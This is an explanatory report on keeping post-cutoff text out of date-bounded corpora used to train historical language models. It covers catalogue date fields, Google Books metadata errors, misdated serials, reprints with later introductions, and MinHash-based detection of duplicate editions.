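# Detecting anachronistic content when building date-bounded text corpora

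## What a date limit on a corpus means and why it is hard to keep

A date-bounded corpus is a collection of text meant to contain nothing written after a chosen day, such as the end of 1930. Researchers build such collections mainly to train language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) only on the writing of one period. The date limit is hard to keep, largely because a single document can have several dates.

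An author might write a novel in 1850 and publish it in 1851. Another publisher reprints it in 1950 with a new introduction, and in 2008 a library scans the reprint and puts the text online. The novel's composition date is 1850, its publication date is 1851, and its printing date, the date of the copy at hand, is 1950. If the cutoff date, the last day from which text may enter the corpus, is 31 December 1930, the novel belongs in the corpus and the introduction does not. But a catalogue date of 1851 would let both in, and a date of 1950 would keep both out.

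The introduction is added matter, which is text that someone other than the author attached, including footnotes, captions, notices and library stamps. Including it in the corpus causes temporal leakage, the presence of text or information from after the cutoff date. If the introduction mentions the Second World War, the mention is an anachronism, which is a word, fact, spelling or usage that could not have appeared at the date the document claims. Leakage can also occur without an anachronism. An introduction from 1950 that discusses only the plot and the author's childhood is still leakage, and a search for modern words may well miss it.

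*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) defines the permitted training text for a cutoff τ as every string σ with date(σ) ≤ τ. Comparing a date with the cutoff is trivial, but the rule assumes that each piece of text has one date and that somebody knows it. Builders of models with recent cutoffs can at least use digital text that carried a date when it appeared. For century-old print, Kocur (2026) points out in *Wieszcz-XIX* that the date is a claim in a catalogue, which the builder has to audit before relying on it.

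### Documents, passages and single facts

When a whole document is later than the date limit, such as a history published in 1955 that a library recorded as 1905, there is usually plenty of evidence of the error because every page is late. The vocabulary, the years mentioned and the title page can all reveal it, and the builder can drop the file.

A leaked passage is harder to detect. If a Victorian novel of 147,000 words has a 3,000-word introduction from 1950, the later text makes up 2% of the file, and any score averaged over the file will look Victorian. The check has to divide the file and judge each part separately. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, name editorial introductions and footnotes among the sources of later text, but the filter they built for their own corpus judged whole documents, so it could only keep a novel with its introduction or discard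 both.

An anachronistic fact can be as small as one name or number in an otherwise authentic sentence. It can also reach a model without any sentence stating it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that an event influences what people write afterwards, and that training on this writing shifts the model's answer even if the test question never appears in it. Nobody can read billions of words looking for this, so the practical check is to train the model and question it. This is how talkie was found to have information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

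### Who needs a date limit, and how strict it has to be

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a historical cutoff date. Asking a modern model to imitate one would be far cheaper, and Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether this works in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905–1914 to continue, and had a second model estimate the date of each continuation from its style. The estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first century, while those for GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, peaked in the right period. On a measure of divergence from the real passages, where zero means no difference, GPT-1914 scored 0.006 and GPT-4o 0.310. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help (0.350).

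Fine-tuning, or further training on period passages, lowered the figure for a smaller version of GPT-4o to 0.002. Expert readers were harder to fool. Given one real passage and three imitations, they picked the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30% of the time. Underwood and colleagues describe training from scratch on period text as the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism, but that guarantee depends on the books being dated correctly.

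They also found that human judgment is an uncertain standard. Three experts judged whether model answers were plausible for a writer in 1914 and agreed 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.554 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). All three found the task difficult and often had to look things up.

How much leakage is acceptable in a vintage model depends on how people use it. A few stray library stamps in the training text are a nuisance in conversation, but leakage matters more when a historian treats the model's answers as evidence. SourceForge's *History LLMs* describes the Zurich models introduced below as "aggregate witnesses" to the written culture of their time. A model trained on later accounts is much less useful for this purpose on the subjects those accounts cover.

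Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, has proposed a stricter use. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence. In this test, the subject of any leaked text matters far more than the quantity. A thousand misdated cookery columns would do no harm, but one popular article on the 1919 eclipse expedition, which measured the bending of starlight near the Sun, could reveal the answer.

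The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it physical observations such as the photoelectric effect. The model mostly failed, but it once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. That answer is interesting only if the training text contained no quantum theory. There is more than one version of Hla's model, and mhla notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". Anyone citing such an answer therefore needs to know which version produced it. Failures are easier to interpret, because leaked physics would, if anything, have helped the model.

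In finance, the usual purpose of a date limit is a back-test, which measures how well a forecasting method would have done in the past. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* separates the as-of date, the limit of what an honest forecaster could have known, from the later date at which the model's training data ends. If such a model is asked whether a country will enter a recession by the last quarter of 2023, and the answer became known before the training data ends, the model may recall it instead of forecasting. Economists call this problem lookahead bias. The paper sets out to estimate how far it makes the model's average error look too small. Some leakage is therefore tolerable in a back-test if the analyst can measure and correct for it. But many trading strategies promise only a slim advantage, and a bias of similar size would be enough to make a strategy with no advantage appear to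 have one.

Linguists use dated text more to study how people used words than for the facts it contains. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, by Fittschen, Li and colleagues, shows that models trained on fairly modest historical corpora, with anachronistic data kept out, can reveal changes in word meaning. A few late documents have little effect on the results for common words, but they can distort the results for rare and new ones. If a 1960 magazine containing "sputnik" is misdated to 1910, the word's first attestation in English (its earliest recorded use) appears nearly half a century too early.

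### Five projects

Several recent projects have faced these problems on a large scale. Descriptions of these projects often give sizes in parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model reads.

- talkie-1930, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, patents and case law. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 for a legal reason: it marks the boundary of the public domain in the United States.

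- TypewriterLM stops at 1913, the last full year before the First World War. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained its 7.24 billion parameters on a corpus of 54 billion tokens. Almost 98% of that corpus comes from Harvard Library's digitised books.

- Wieszcz-XIX is a Polish corpus of 294,369 documents, or about 3.1 billion words, from 1800 to 1918. Szymon Kocur, an independent researcher in Warsaw, built it mostly from periodical issues. The models that go with it are small (the largest has 349 million parameters), but Kocur gives an unusually full account of the corpus's defects.

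- Ranke-4B comes from the University of Zurich and is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each, trained on 80 billion tokens. daily.dev, a site for software developers, lists cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

- GPT-1900 is Hla's model, with 3.29 billion parameters and a cutoff at the start of 1900. The stricter version with only pre-1900 text was the starting point for further training on physics writing from the same period.

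A model trained on a clean corpus only continues text, so to make it answer questions, its makers train it again on pairs of instructions and answers, which can also contain writing from after the date limit. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* applies the same date rule to both stages of training. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses a small modern model, gpt-5-nano, to label each example as timeless or time-sensitive and keeps the timeless ones, which make up most of every dataset.

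Luo and colleagues think removing explicit facts is not enough, because modern phrasing carries modern assumptions. They restrict their answers to words from a source passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, but then used a present-day Claude model to grade talkie's answers. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour more modern. An earlier version answered in listicles after this process.

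### Terms for measuring leakage

Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts page images into text. Most of its errors don't involve dates. For example, one machine transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* turned "everything" into "everytliinff". Other errors look exactly like leakage, as when Kocur found the year 1989 in the text of an old Polish encyclopedia where the printed page had 1289.

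A detector's sensitivity is the share of leaked documents that it catches. Its false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate documents that it wrongly flags, such as a genuine 1908 text, also found by Kocur, about a loan with repayments running to 1968. Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents contains 100 leaks, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 90 leaks but also flags 999 legitimate documents, so more than nine flags in ten are wrong. The ten leaks it misses are the residue, the later text that remains after filtering. When leaks are this rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate means that somebody has to read the flagged documents or accept throwing away many legitimate ones.

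Bits per byte measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Luo and colleagues calculate it by dividing the model's negative log-likelihood for the text, in natural-log units, by ln 2 times the text's length in bytes. If a model gives a 40-byte sentence a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the sentence scores 40 bits, or 1.0 bit per byte; at 2⁻⁶⁴, it scores 1.6 bits per byte. Counting bytes allows comparison between models that divide words into tokens differently. Levine and colleagues used this measure to score nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. talkie's bits per byte rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

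### Routes by which later text enters

| Route | Example | What leaks | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong catalogue date | A library records a book of 1955 as 1905 | Whole document | Other catalogues, the title page, the book's own vocabulary |
| Reprint or later edition under the original date | The 1950 introduction to the novel of 1850 | Passage | Front matter and notes, apart from the main text |
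| Later translation of an older work | Kocur found translations still in copyright in a corpus meant to end in 1918 | Whole document | The translator's name and dates |
| Library marks | Luo and colleagues removed "Harvard College Library" stamps | Passage | Phrases that recur across many files |
| Notices from a scanning service | A model of London text from 1800–1875 still produces "Digitized by Google" | Passage | First and last pages, repeated lines |
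| Transcription software | Levine and colleagues found that newer AI transcribers insert modern facts | Single fact | The page image beside the transcription |
| Digital page edited after its stated date | A web article of 2019 gains a paragraph in 2021 | Passage or single fact | Archived copies of the page |
| Later text in instruction training | A present-day model writes or grades the answers | Facts, phrasing and manner | The instruction data, separately from the corpus |

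## Wrong dates in library and archive records

Corpus builders who filter a large collection by date usually compare the cutoff date with a single year recorded for each volume. A librarian entered that year in a catalogue, sometimes decades ago. The library then gave a copy of the record to whoever scanned the book, and the copy was passed on with the text. A mistake at any of these steps can put a book from 1955 into a corpus that ends in 1930.

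### The date fields in a catalogue record

Most research libraries keep their records in MARC, a format that the Library of Congress maintains. The dates are in field 008, which holds a one-letter code for the type of date and two four-digit years, Date 1 and Date 2, according to the manual page for the field, Library of Congress' *008* (2026). The meaning of the years depends on the letter. The years in this table are the manual's examples.

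| Code | Type of publication | Date 1 | Date 2 | Result of reading only Date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | One date, known or probable | 1969 (the cataloguer's guess) | Blank | A guess looks like a known year |
| q | Uncertain date within a range | 1963, the earliest possible | 1966, the latest possible | The book gets the earliest possible year |
| r | Reprint | 1983, the reprint | 1857, the original | The printing date |
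| m | Work in several volumes | 1972, the first volume | 1975, the last volume | Every volume gets the first year |
| d | Serial that has ended | 1928, the first issue | 1941, the last issue | Every issue gets the first year |
| c | Serial still running | 1984, the first issue | 9999 | Every issue gets the first year |
| n | Unknown date | uuuu | uuuu | No year |

A serial, such as a journal or newspaper, comes out in parts with no planned end, so its record gives 9999 as the end date while it is still being published. The letter u stands for an unknown digit, so 18uu means some year in the nineteenth century. A program can recognise these placeholders and set the record aside, but guesses are harder to spot. A cataloguer who thinks an undated book is from about 1946 enters 1946 with the code s, the same as for a book with 1946 on its title page. The "ca." or question mark showing that the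 date is a guess appears only in a different field.

A program has to read the code letter before choosing a year, because neither Date 1 nor Date 2 is safe for every code. Date 2 is the cautious choice for an uncertain date or a work in several volumes, because it is the latest year the text could have. For a reprint, Date 2 is the year of the original, so a program that always took Date 2 would put the 1983 reprint in 1857.

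Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, describe how these fields came to accompany the Harvard books that make up nearly all of TypewriterLM's corpus. talkie drew on the same collection (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026, *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*). Harvard Library gave its MARC records to Google, which scanned the books, and the researchers got the records and scans together from Google. To see which periods the collection covers, they used Date 1 where they could and Date 2 otherwise. They rejected empty dates, dates containing a u, the date 9999, all serials, and records whose date type nobody had coded. Of 1,075,899 records, 729,604 (67.81%) had a valid date under these rules.

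Falling back on Date 2 is risky for reprints. The manual has an example of an undated reprint where Date 1 is uuuu and Date 2 is 1963, the year of the original. In the same way, an undated 1950s reprint of an 1890 book could be misdated to 1890.

Copies of records also go out of date. If a librarian corrects the year in a record, copies already sent out keep the wrong year until somebody sends a new copy. MARC field 005 gives the time of the latest change, so anyone holding two versions of a record can tell which is newer.

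### Default years, typing errors and the wrong book

Google Books combined records from more than a hundred sources. Its errors are unusually well documented because a critic listed them publicly and Google responded. In *Google Books*, a talk at Berkeley, Nunberg (2009) called the combined records a "metadata mess". In the article *Google's Book Search*, Nunberg searched for famous people in books dated before they were born and got 115 hits for Greta Garbo, 325 for Woody Allen and 29 for Barack Obama. A search for "candy bar" before 1920 found 66 books, 46 of them misdated.

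Nunberg did not take that 70% as the error rate for the whole collection. A search for a modern phrase in supposedly old books will mostly find misdated ones, however rare they are. But Nunberg argued that even if only 5% of the dates were wrong, hundreds of thousands of books would be misdated.

Jon Orwant, who managed the metadata team at Google Books, replied in a comment on Language Log's *Serial improvement* (2009). He estimated that there were millions of errors of all kinds, and had traced many of Nunberg's examples to their causes. A Brazilian supplier of records used 1899 whenever it had no date, so Stephen King's *Christine* and 250,000 other books were dated to that year. A supplier in New Jersey did the same with 1905, which was a large part of why so many books seemed to mention the Internet before 1950. *The Bonfire of the Vanities* was dated 1888 because somebody had mistyped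 1988. A French catalogue gave 1848 as the date of Henry James's *What Maisie Knew*, which came out in 1897.

Default years like 1899 are more dangerous than MARC's placeholders because they look like real dates. In bulk they can be detected, because one year ends up with far more books than its neighbours. Google responded by ignoring the date 1899 only in records from its Brazilian supplier. A single typing error doesn't produce such a spike, and whether it matters depends on the corpus's cutoff date. O'Toole (2022), in *Google Books dating error category*, reports years in which a zero had replaced a nine, so that 1893 became 1803. This does no harm to a corpus that ends in 1930, but replacing a five with a zero would turn 1955 into 1905 and wrongly admit the book.

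Sometimes a volume is linked to a correct record for a different book. A British library had linked the barcode of a French scientific volume from 1740 to its record for *Household Words*, the magazine that Charles Dickens edited. Google similarly linked the record for an 1818 treatise to a modern book by Barbara Taylor Bradford. In another case, two books were scanned one after the other with no boundary between them. More careful entry of dates would not prevent these errors. The Harvard dataset also uses the barcode as each volume's main identifier, so any such mix-up during scanning would carry over into it.

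Google had dozens of records with the right year for *Christine* and still kept the one with 1899. Orwant explained that an outlying date is occasionally correct, because an old book can share its title with a modern one. Keeping such records makes sense for a search engine, whose users can check the book themselves. A wrong inclusion does more harm in a date-bounded corpus, so its builder would do better to leave out a book with an outlying date.

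Google expected the corrections prompted by Nunberg's criticism to improve nearly a million records. Two years later Nunberg still thought the changes were "a drop in a greatly enlarged ocean", according to infoDOCKET's *Metadata* (2011).

### Serials

A date filter can mishandle serials even when every field is correct, because one record often describes the whole run. The manual's Berlin journal ran from 1928 to 1941, with one volume a year. If the cutoff is the end of 1930, a filter on Date 1 admits all 14 volumes, 11 of which are too late. Filtering on Date 2 instead rejects the whole run, including the three volumes that belong.

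Google Books used to date serials by their first issue. Language Log cites a November 1956 issue of *Boeing Magazine* that Google had dated 1934. By August 2009 Google had started using the date of the bound volume, but O'Toole wrote in 2022 that a colleague had again reported issues dated to the year their series began.

The same error affected TypewriterLM. Cargnelutti and colleagues had left serials out of their count of dates because their date fields tend to give a publication's lifespan. Luo and colleagues, however, filtered the collection by each record's primary date, which for a journal can be the year it began. They discovered the problem only after training, when the model gave answers about events after 1913 during a test on historical events and some manual questioning. They then searched the corpus for passages that could have supplied these answers and traced two answers to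 likely sources.

One of the model's answers gave 27 November 1918 as the date Czecho-Slovakia became a republic. The likely source is a volume of *Mineral resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. The volume describes the new republic's territory and dates its declaration to 18 October 1918. Since the two dates differ, the model may also have learned about the republic from other late text.

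The other answer, that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation, came from the first version of the model. Luo and colleagues found a matching passage in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The passage credits Martin Luther King and the civil rights movement with several laws, including the Fair Housing Act. That act dates from 1968, so the volume is at least 55 years too late for the corpus, and its recorded date is wrong by at least 179 years. The second version of the model does not reproduce the answer exactly. They had not found a source for a third leak, an answer that dated the International Labour Organization to 1919.

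The United States government publishes both series, and its works are in the public domain from the day they appear. This probably explains why a collection of public-domain books contained a House Journal from after 1968. It also means that checking a text's copyright status cannot replace checking its date.

The later release of the Harvard books may contain a similar case. Lowry-Duda and colleagues measured how well a modern language model predicts the books of each decade. Older books are generally harder to predict, but those of the 1660s were unusually easy because 58 of the 79 English volumes were *Acts and Resolves passed by the General Court*, the legislative record of Massachusetts. Lowry-Duda and colleagues attributed the volumes' predictability to clean scans and formulaic legal prose. It seems more likely that a long series got a single early date, since 58 volumes is a lot of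 printing for a small colony in ten years, and Massachusetts was still publishing its laws under that title in the twentieth century.

Multivolume works can be misdated in the same way, over a shorter span. If the first volume of a history came out in 1928 and the last in 1935, Date 1 places the whole set before a cutoff at the end of 1930. Excluding serials does not remove these works, because they have a different code.

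Periodicals can still be dated when each issue has its own catalogue record and year, as in the scanned part of Wieszcz-XIX, the Polish corpus, where 94.2% of the documents are periodical issues. The error arises when the library has one record for the whole run and the builder applies its date to every volume.

### How often are the dates wrong?

In *An Assessment of Google Books' Metadata*, James and Weiss (2012) checked 400 randomly chosen records and found errors in 36% of them, a higher rate than they would expect in an ordinary library catalogue. That figure covers author, title, publisher and year together, so the rate for years alone must be lower, possibly much lower.

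*Manually annotated dates of first publication for 2,706 books* compares the dates recorded in HathiTrust, a shared repository of books scanned by libraries, with first-publication dates that researchers looked up by hand. The same research group estimated that the two dates differ by at least ten years for about 10% of HathiTrust books. Many of these records correctly give the printing date of a reprint, such as a 1920 edition of *Pride and Prejudice*.

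The direction of a date error matters most for a date-bounded corpus, because later text gets in only when the recorded year is too early. To estimate how often this happens in a particular corpus, a builder needs to sample the volumes that passed the filter and have someone check each one's date against the page images. The 36% and 10% figures don't measure this, so neither would be a sensible estimate of leakage.

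### The provenance check in Wieszcz-XIX

Kocur came close to such a check for one part of the Polish corpus. Most of its scans came from Polish digital libraries, but 3,978 documents had reached the Internet Archive by other routes, and Kocur looked up the source of each. Thirteen were scans from the archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright, and 27 were uploaded by members of the public without a rights statement. The date field did not indicate a problem with any of these 40 documents.

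This is less surprising than it sounds, because Kocur had collected the documents by searching the archive for items dated 1800 to 1918, which excluded any item with a later date in its record. The check found anachronistic items that filtering by recorded date could not remove.

The 40 documents may also not all be leaks. Kocur removed the 13 lending scans but kept the 27 uploads, which passed every test of their wording. A missing rights statement is not evidence that a text is late. If the 13 scans were all modern editions, at least 0.33% of the documents in this group had misleading dates. That rate can't be applied to the rest of the corpus, where libraries had catalogued their own holdings.

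A match between the year in an Internet Archive identifier and the year in the catalogue doesn't prove that the date is right, because whoever uploads a scan may well build the identifier from the catalogue record. Kocur also reports that the two years match for 98.6% of the 166,648 documents whose identifiers contain a year. But if a librarian typed 1905 for 1955 and the uploader copied it, the two years would match and both would be wrong. If every identifier were copied from the catalogue, agreement would be 100% even if 2% of the catalogue years were wrong.

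The figure measures whether the fields are consistent, which is all that Kocur concludes from it. The disagreements are more useful than the agreements, because when the two years differ, as they do in about 2,300 documents, at least one must be wrong or refer to something else, such as the start of a series. Somebody could check those documents by hand. The comparison is impossible for the remaining 125,000 or so scanned documents because their identifiers have no year.

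Fields within a single MARC record have the same problem. According to the manual, cataloguers take the years in field 008 mostly from the publication details elsewhere in the record. One of Nunberg's examples was a book by Virginia Woolf dated 1900, and Orwant found that year in two fields of the same British record. Agreement between dates is good evidence only when they come from separate sources, such as the catalogue and the printed page.

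### Repairs and what they cost

The best way to correct dates for serials and sets is to find the year of each volume. Libraries often record it in a label such as "v. 19, 1919". The fields that Cargnelutti and colleagues list for the Harvard books include no separate field for this year, but they do include a link to each volume's HathiTrust page, where a builder could look for it. This method loses little text, mainly volumes without a label and volumes that straddle the cutoff. Language Log describes a zoology volume with papers from both 1919 and 1920, which a builder with a cutoff at the end of 1919 would have to split or drop.

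Authors' birth and death dates provide an independent check on a record's date. A book dated 1905 by an author born in 1925 has the wrong date or the wrong author. A death date can also show that a text is older than the available copy. If the author died in 1920, the text was written by then, even if the only copy is from 1950, though an editor may have added later material. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026), in *Common Corpus*, show that looking up these dates is feasible on a large scale. They used Wikidata, a public database, to find authors' death years and establish copyright, but a corpus builder could use the same years to check dates.

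An author's death after the cutoff is weak evidence that a text is too late, because many people who were alive in 1950 had published before 1918. Kocur counted 1,116 documents, out of 2,714 in the transcribed part of Wieszcz-XIX, whose author or translator outlived 1918. Only 90 documents were certainly text from after the cutoff. Excluding everyone who outlived the cutoff would discard 41% of this source, or about twelve documents for each one known to be too late. Authors' dates are also of little use for newspapers and official reports. Kocur's catalogue names a creator who died in 1956 or later for 915 documents, but 849 of these are periodical issues, and the person named is an editor.

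When Langlais and colleagues could not identify an author, they used a much earlier limit and kept only works from before 1884. They applied the same limit to whole collections, including their Spanish and Dutch books. This safety margin protects against dates that are wrong by a few decades, but it also excludes many correctly dated works. About 45% of the Harvard volumes with a valid date fall between 1890 and 1929, and a builder with a 1930 cutoff would lose all of them by applying such a margin. The worst serials would still pass, including *Mineral resources of the United States*, with its starting year of 1882.

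The title page is the most direct evidence of when a book was printed. To check a catalogue date against it, a program has to find the opening pages, pick out a year near the publisher's name, and convert any Roman numerals. Lowry-Duda and colleagues have done part of this for the Harvard books with a classifier that separates the main text from the pages before and after it and is right 97% of the time. The check has to run before other cleaning, which can remove the dates. Luo and colleagues deleted publishers' lines from title pages as added matter, and a filter that Kocur used against badly scanned lines also removed 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029.

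Dates taken from title pages can also be wrong. OCR can misread a digit, some books have no date, and a reprint may reproduce the original title page. People make mistakes too, and Orwant thought that wrong dates taken from the opening pages were more likely to come from Google's own staff than from outside. A language model could handle layouts that defeat a simple search for digits, but for a famous novel it might give the year from its training data instead of the one on the page. *Help or hype?* (Klose and Goldstein, 2026) explored using AI for the easier task of putting catalogue dates into a standard format, which helps programs read the dates but doesn't correct wrong years.

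How much text is lost by using title pages depends on how disagreements with the catalogue are handled. Suppose the catalogue date is wrong for 2% of volumes, the program misreads 5% of title pages, and the errors are independent. Both dates will be wrong for only 0.1% of volumes, and the two wrong dates will rarely match. Keeping only the volumes whose dates match would therefore remove nearly all the errors, but it would discard about 7% of the collection, plus every volume without a readable title page. Checking the disagreements by hand would recover much of this text.

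The simplest fix is to drop every record without a dependable year. Under the rules that Cargnelutti and colleagues used, this would remove 346,295 of the Harvard records, almost a third, though some of these have no scanned text anyway. The loss would also be uneven, since it would include all journals, official reports and other serials. A milder rule is to keep a serial if its record shows that it ended before the cutoff. This would have excluded the House Journal, which is still running, and kept any journal that closed in 1900. The rule loses the early volumes of every serial that continued past the cutoff, including more than a century of the House Journal if the cutoff is 1913.

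## Reprints, later editions, translations and added notes

Even when a reprint's catalogue record is correct, a corpus builder has to choose which of its dates to use. Using the year the author wrote or first published the work admits modern editions, along with everything their editors added. Using the year of printing excludes old text that survives only in later copies.

### Five volumes under two policies

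Suppose the cutoff is the end of 1930 and a library has scanned these five volumes.

| Volume | What belongs in the corpus | Dating by the work | Dating by the printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel of 1851, first edition | All of it | Keeps it, correctly | Keeps it, correctly |
| The same novel, reprinted in 1950 with a new introduction | The novel | Keeps everything, including the introduction | Discards everything |
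| Novel of 1880, scanned only from a plain reprint of 1935 | All of it | Keeps it, correctly | Discards it |
| French novel of 1862 in an English translation of 1955 | Nothing | Keeps it | Discards it, correctly |
| Diary of the 1840s, first printed in 1938 with an editor's footnotes | The diary | Keeps everything, including the footnotes | Discards everything |

Each policy handles two of the five volumes correctly. Dating by the work causes three leaks, while dating by the printing causes none. Dating by the printing permanently loses only two texts, the 1880 novel and the diary, because the corpus still has the 1851 novel in its first edition. Neither policy can handle the 1950 reprint or the diary correctly.

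If leakage is the main worry, the printing date is therefore the safer choice. How much text it excludes depends on how long after first publication the scanned copies were printed. Bamman, Carney and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Date of First Publication in a Large-Scale Digital Library*, measured this delay for public-domain books in HathiTrust. It was at least 25 years for 3.3% of a random sample and 5.5% of a sample of fiction. The problem is worse for famous authors. Nearly all of HathiTrust's copies of Jane Austen date from after her death in 1817, and its earliest *Persuasion* was printed in 1863. Dating by the printing would keep that copy in a corpus that ends in 1930 but leave a corpus that ends in 1850 without *Persuasion*.

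*Common Library 1.0* (2019) applies a stricter rule still, accepting only first editions of Victorian novels. Among 1838 novels by women, a scanned first edition exists for 24 of the 28 whose author wrote several novels, but for only 6 of the 9 whose author wrote just one. Nine novels are too few to show the size of the gap, but there is good reason to expect one, because a novel that many libraries bought is more likely to have reached a library that later scanned its shelves. A corpus limited to first editions therefore probably over-represents established authors.

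Work dates also follow conventions that may not suit a date-bounded corpus. Bamman and colleagues wanted to study cultural history, so they dated the core work and ignored any prefaces and notes. Filtering by their date for the 1950 reprint would let its introduction into the corpus. They left compilations, about 20% of the books they tried to date, undated because the pieces in a volume of letters or collected stories can come from different years. They also left out abridgments such as *The Student's Hume* of 1859, which adds the findings of "recent historians" to David Hume's eighteenth-century history without marking where. The printing date is the only safe one to use for such a book.

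### Finding reprints by their shared wording

A reprint is usually a near-duplicate, a document that shares most of its wording with another. A corpus builder who finds near-duplicates can replace a late copy with an early one. Comparing every pair directly is impractical in a large collection such as Wieszcz-XIX, which started with 298,102 documents, or about 44 billion pairs. Kocur used a standard shortcut called MinHash, which works in four steps.

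1. The program cuts each document into overlapping five-word sequences. "It is a truth universally acknowledged" gives two: "it is a truth universally" and "is a truth universally acknowledged".

2. The similarity of two documents is the number of different sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either. This is called Jaccard similarity. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no sequence in common. A 147,000-word novel and a reprint of it with a 3,000-word introduction score about 0.98, if the transcriptions are perfect.

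3. To avoid comparing full sets, the program turns every sequence into a number with a scrambling function and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, and the two minimums are equal only if it comes from a shared one. The chance of a match is therefore the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 64 different functions gives each document a signature of 64 numbers.

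4. The program divides each signature into 8 bands of 8 rows, or numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. The program can find such pairs by sorting, without going through all 44 billion.

For a pair with similarity s, all the numbers in one band agree with probability s⁸, and at least one of the 8 bands agrees with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)⁸. At a similarity of 0.8, Kocur's threshold for a duplicate, s⁸ is about 0.168, so the chance of finding the pair is 1 − 0.832⁸, or about 0.77.

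| Similarity | Chance that one band agrees | Chance of finding the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 99% |

This division therefore misses nearly a quarter of the pairs exactly at the threshold. Dividing the same 64 numbers into 16 bands of 4 would find more than 99.9% of the pairs at the threshold. But it would also flag 64% of the pairs with a similarity of 0.5 as candidates, which the program would have to check and reject.

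Kocur's search found 411 groups of duplicates, 322 of which were exact copies. Kocur kept the longest document in each group and removed the other 418, which made up 0.225% of the corpus by bytes. Many of the duplicates were repeated uploads of the same scan, or newspaper issues that a library had catalogued under several identifiers.

Kocur kept the longest copy to avoid repetition, which is reasonable for that purpose. But the longest copy of a novel may well be the one with an added introduction, so a builder who wants to exclude later text should keep the earliest printing instead.

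### Why many editions escape

Kocur points out that 0.225% is a lower bound. A clean transcription and an old scan of the same work share few five-word sequences if their spelling differs. Polish print before 1918 often had *komisya* where modern editions have *komisja*, and one changed word breaks up to five sequences. If an editor has respelled one word in ten, spread evenly through the text, only 59% of the sequences survive, the similarity drops to about 0.42, and the chance of finding the pair is below 1%.

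Transcription errors have a similar effect. The scanned passages that Kocur could correct by hand had 31 word errors in 658 words, or 4.7%. If errors at this rate fell independently in two scans of the same printing, the similarity would be only about 0.45. Real errors cluster, which leaves more sequences intact. Even so, Kocur found copies of the same newspaper issues with a similarity of about 0.75, just under the threshold. The search was therefore good at finding repeated files but much worse at finding separate scans or editions of a work.

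Looser settings help. Bamman and colleagues used three-word sequences and signatures of 500 numbers, and treated two books as near-duplicates if 150 of the numbers agreed, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.3. Two editions with one word in ten respelled would score about 0.57, well above that threshold. A novel would also match a volume that contains it and two others of the same length. That match is useful for dating the novel, but a program that deletes one of each matching pair could delete the volume and lose the other two novels. Another option is to match on a temporary copy with modernised spelling and leave the corpus unchanged.

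Containment is a better measure when one text is part of another. It is the share of a document's sequences that occur anywhere in a second text, however long that text is. Kocur used it after removing duplicates, to check whether any test documents also appeared in the training text. Of 2,944 test documents, 180 (about 6%) had at least half of their sequences in the training text. Containment could also detect an 1880 short story in a 1950 anthology, but it depends on exact wording too, so it still fails when spellings differ.

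### Dating a work by its earliest copy

A builder who has grouped the copies of a work can date their shared text to no later than the earliest printing. If a 1935 reprint matches an 1890 copy, for example, the wording they share existed by 1890. It is then usually simplest to use the 1890 copy and drop the reprint.

Bamman and colleagues tested this dating method against first-publication dates they had looked up by hand. They grouped books either by their wording, as above, or by a much cruder rule that matched two records if the first 25 characters of both the author and the title were the same. The table gives the average error in years.

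| Method | Random sample | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| HathiTrust's own date | 3.12 | 4.68 |
| Earliest copy with the same author and title | 2.36 | 3.12 |
| Earliest copy with similar wording | 2.60 | 3.52 |
| Earliest copy found by either method | 2.74 | 2.82 |

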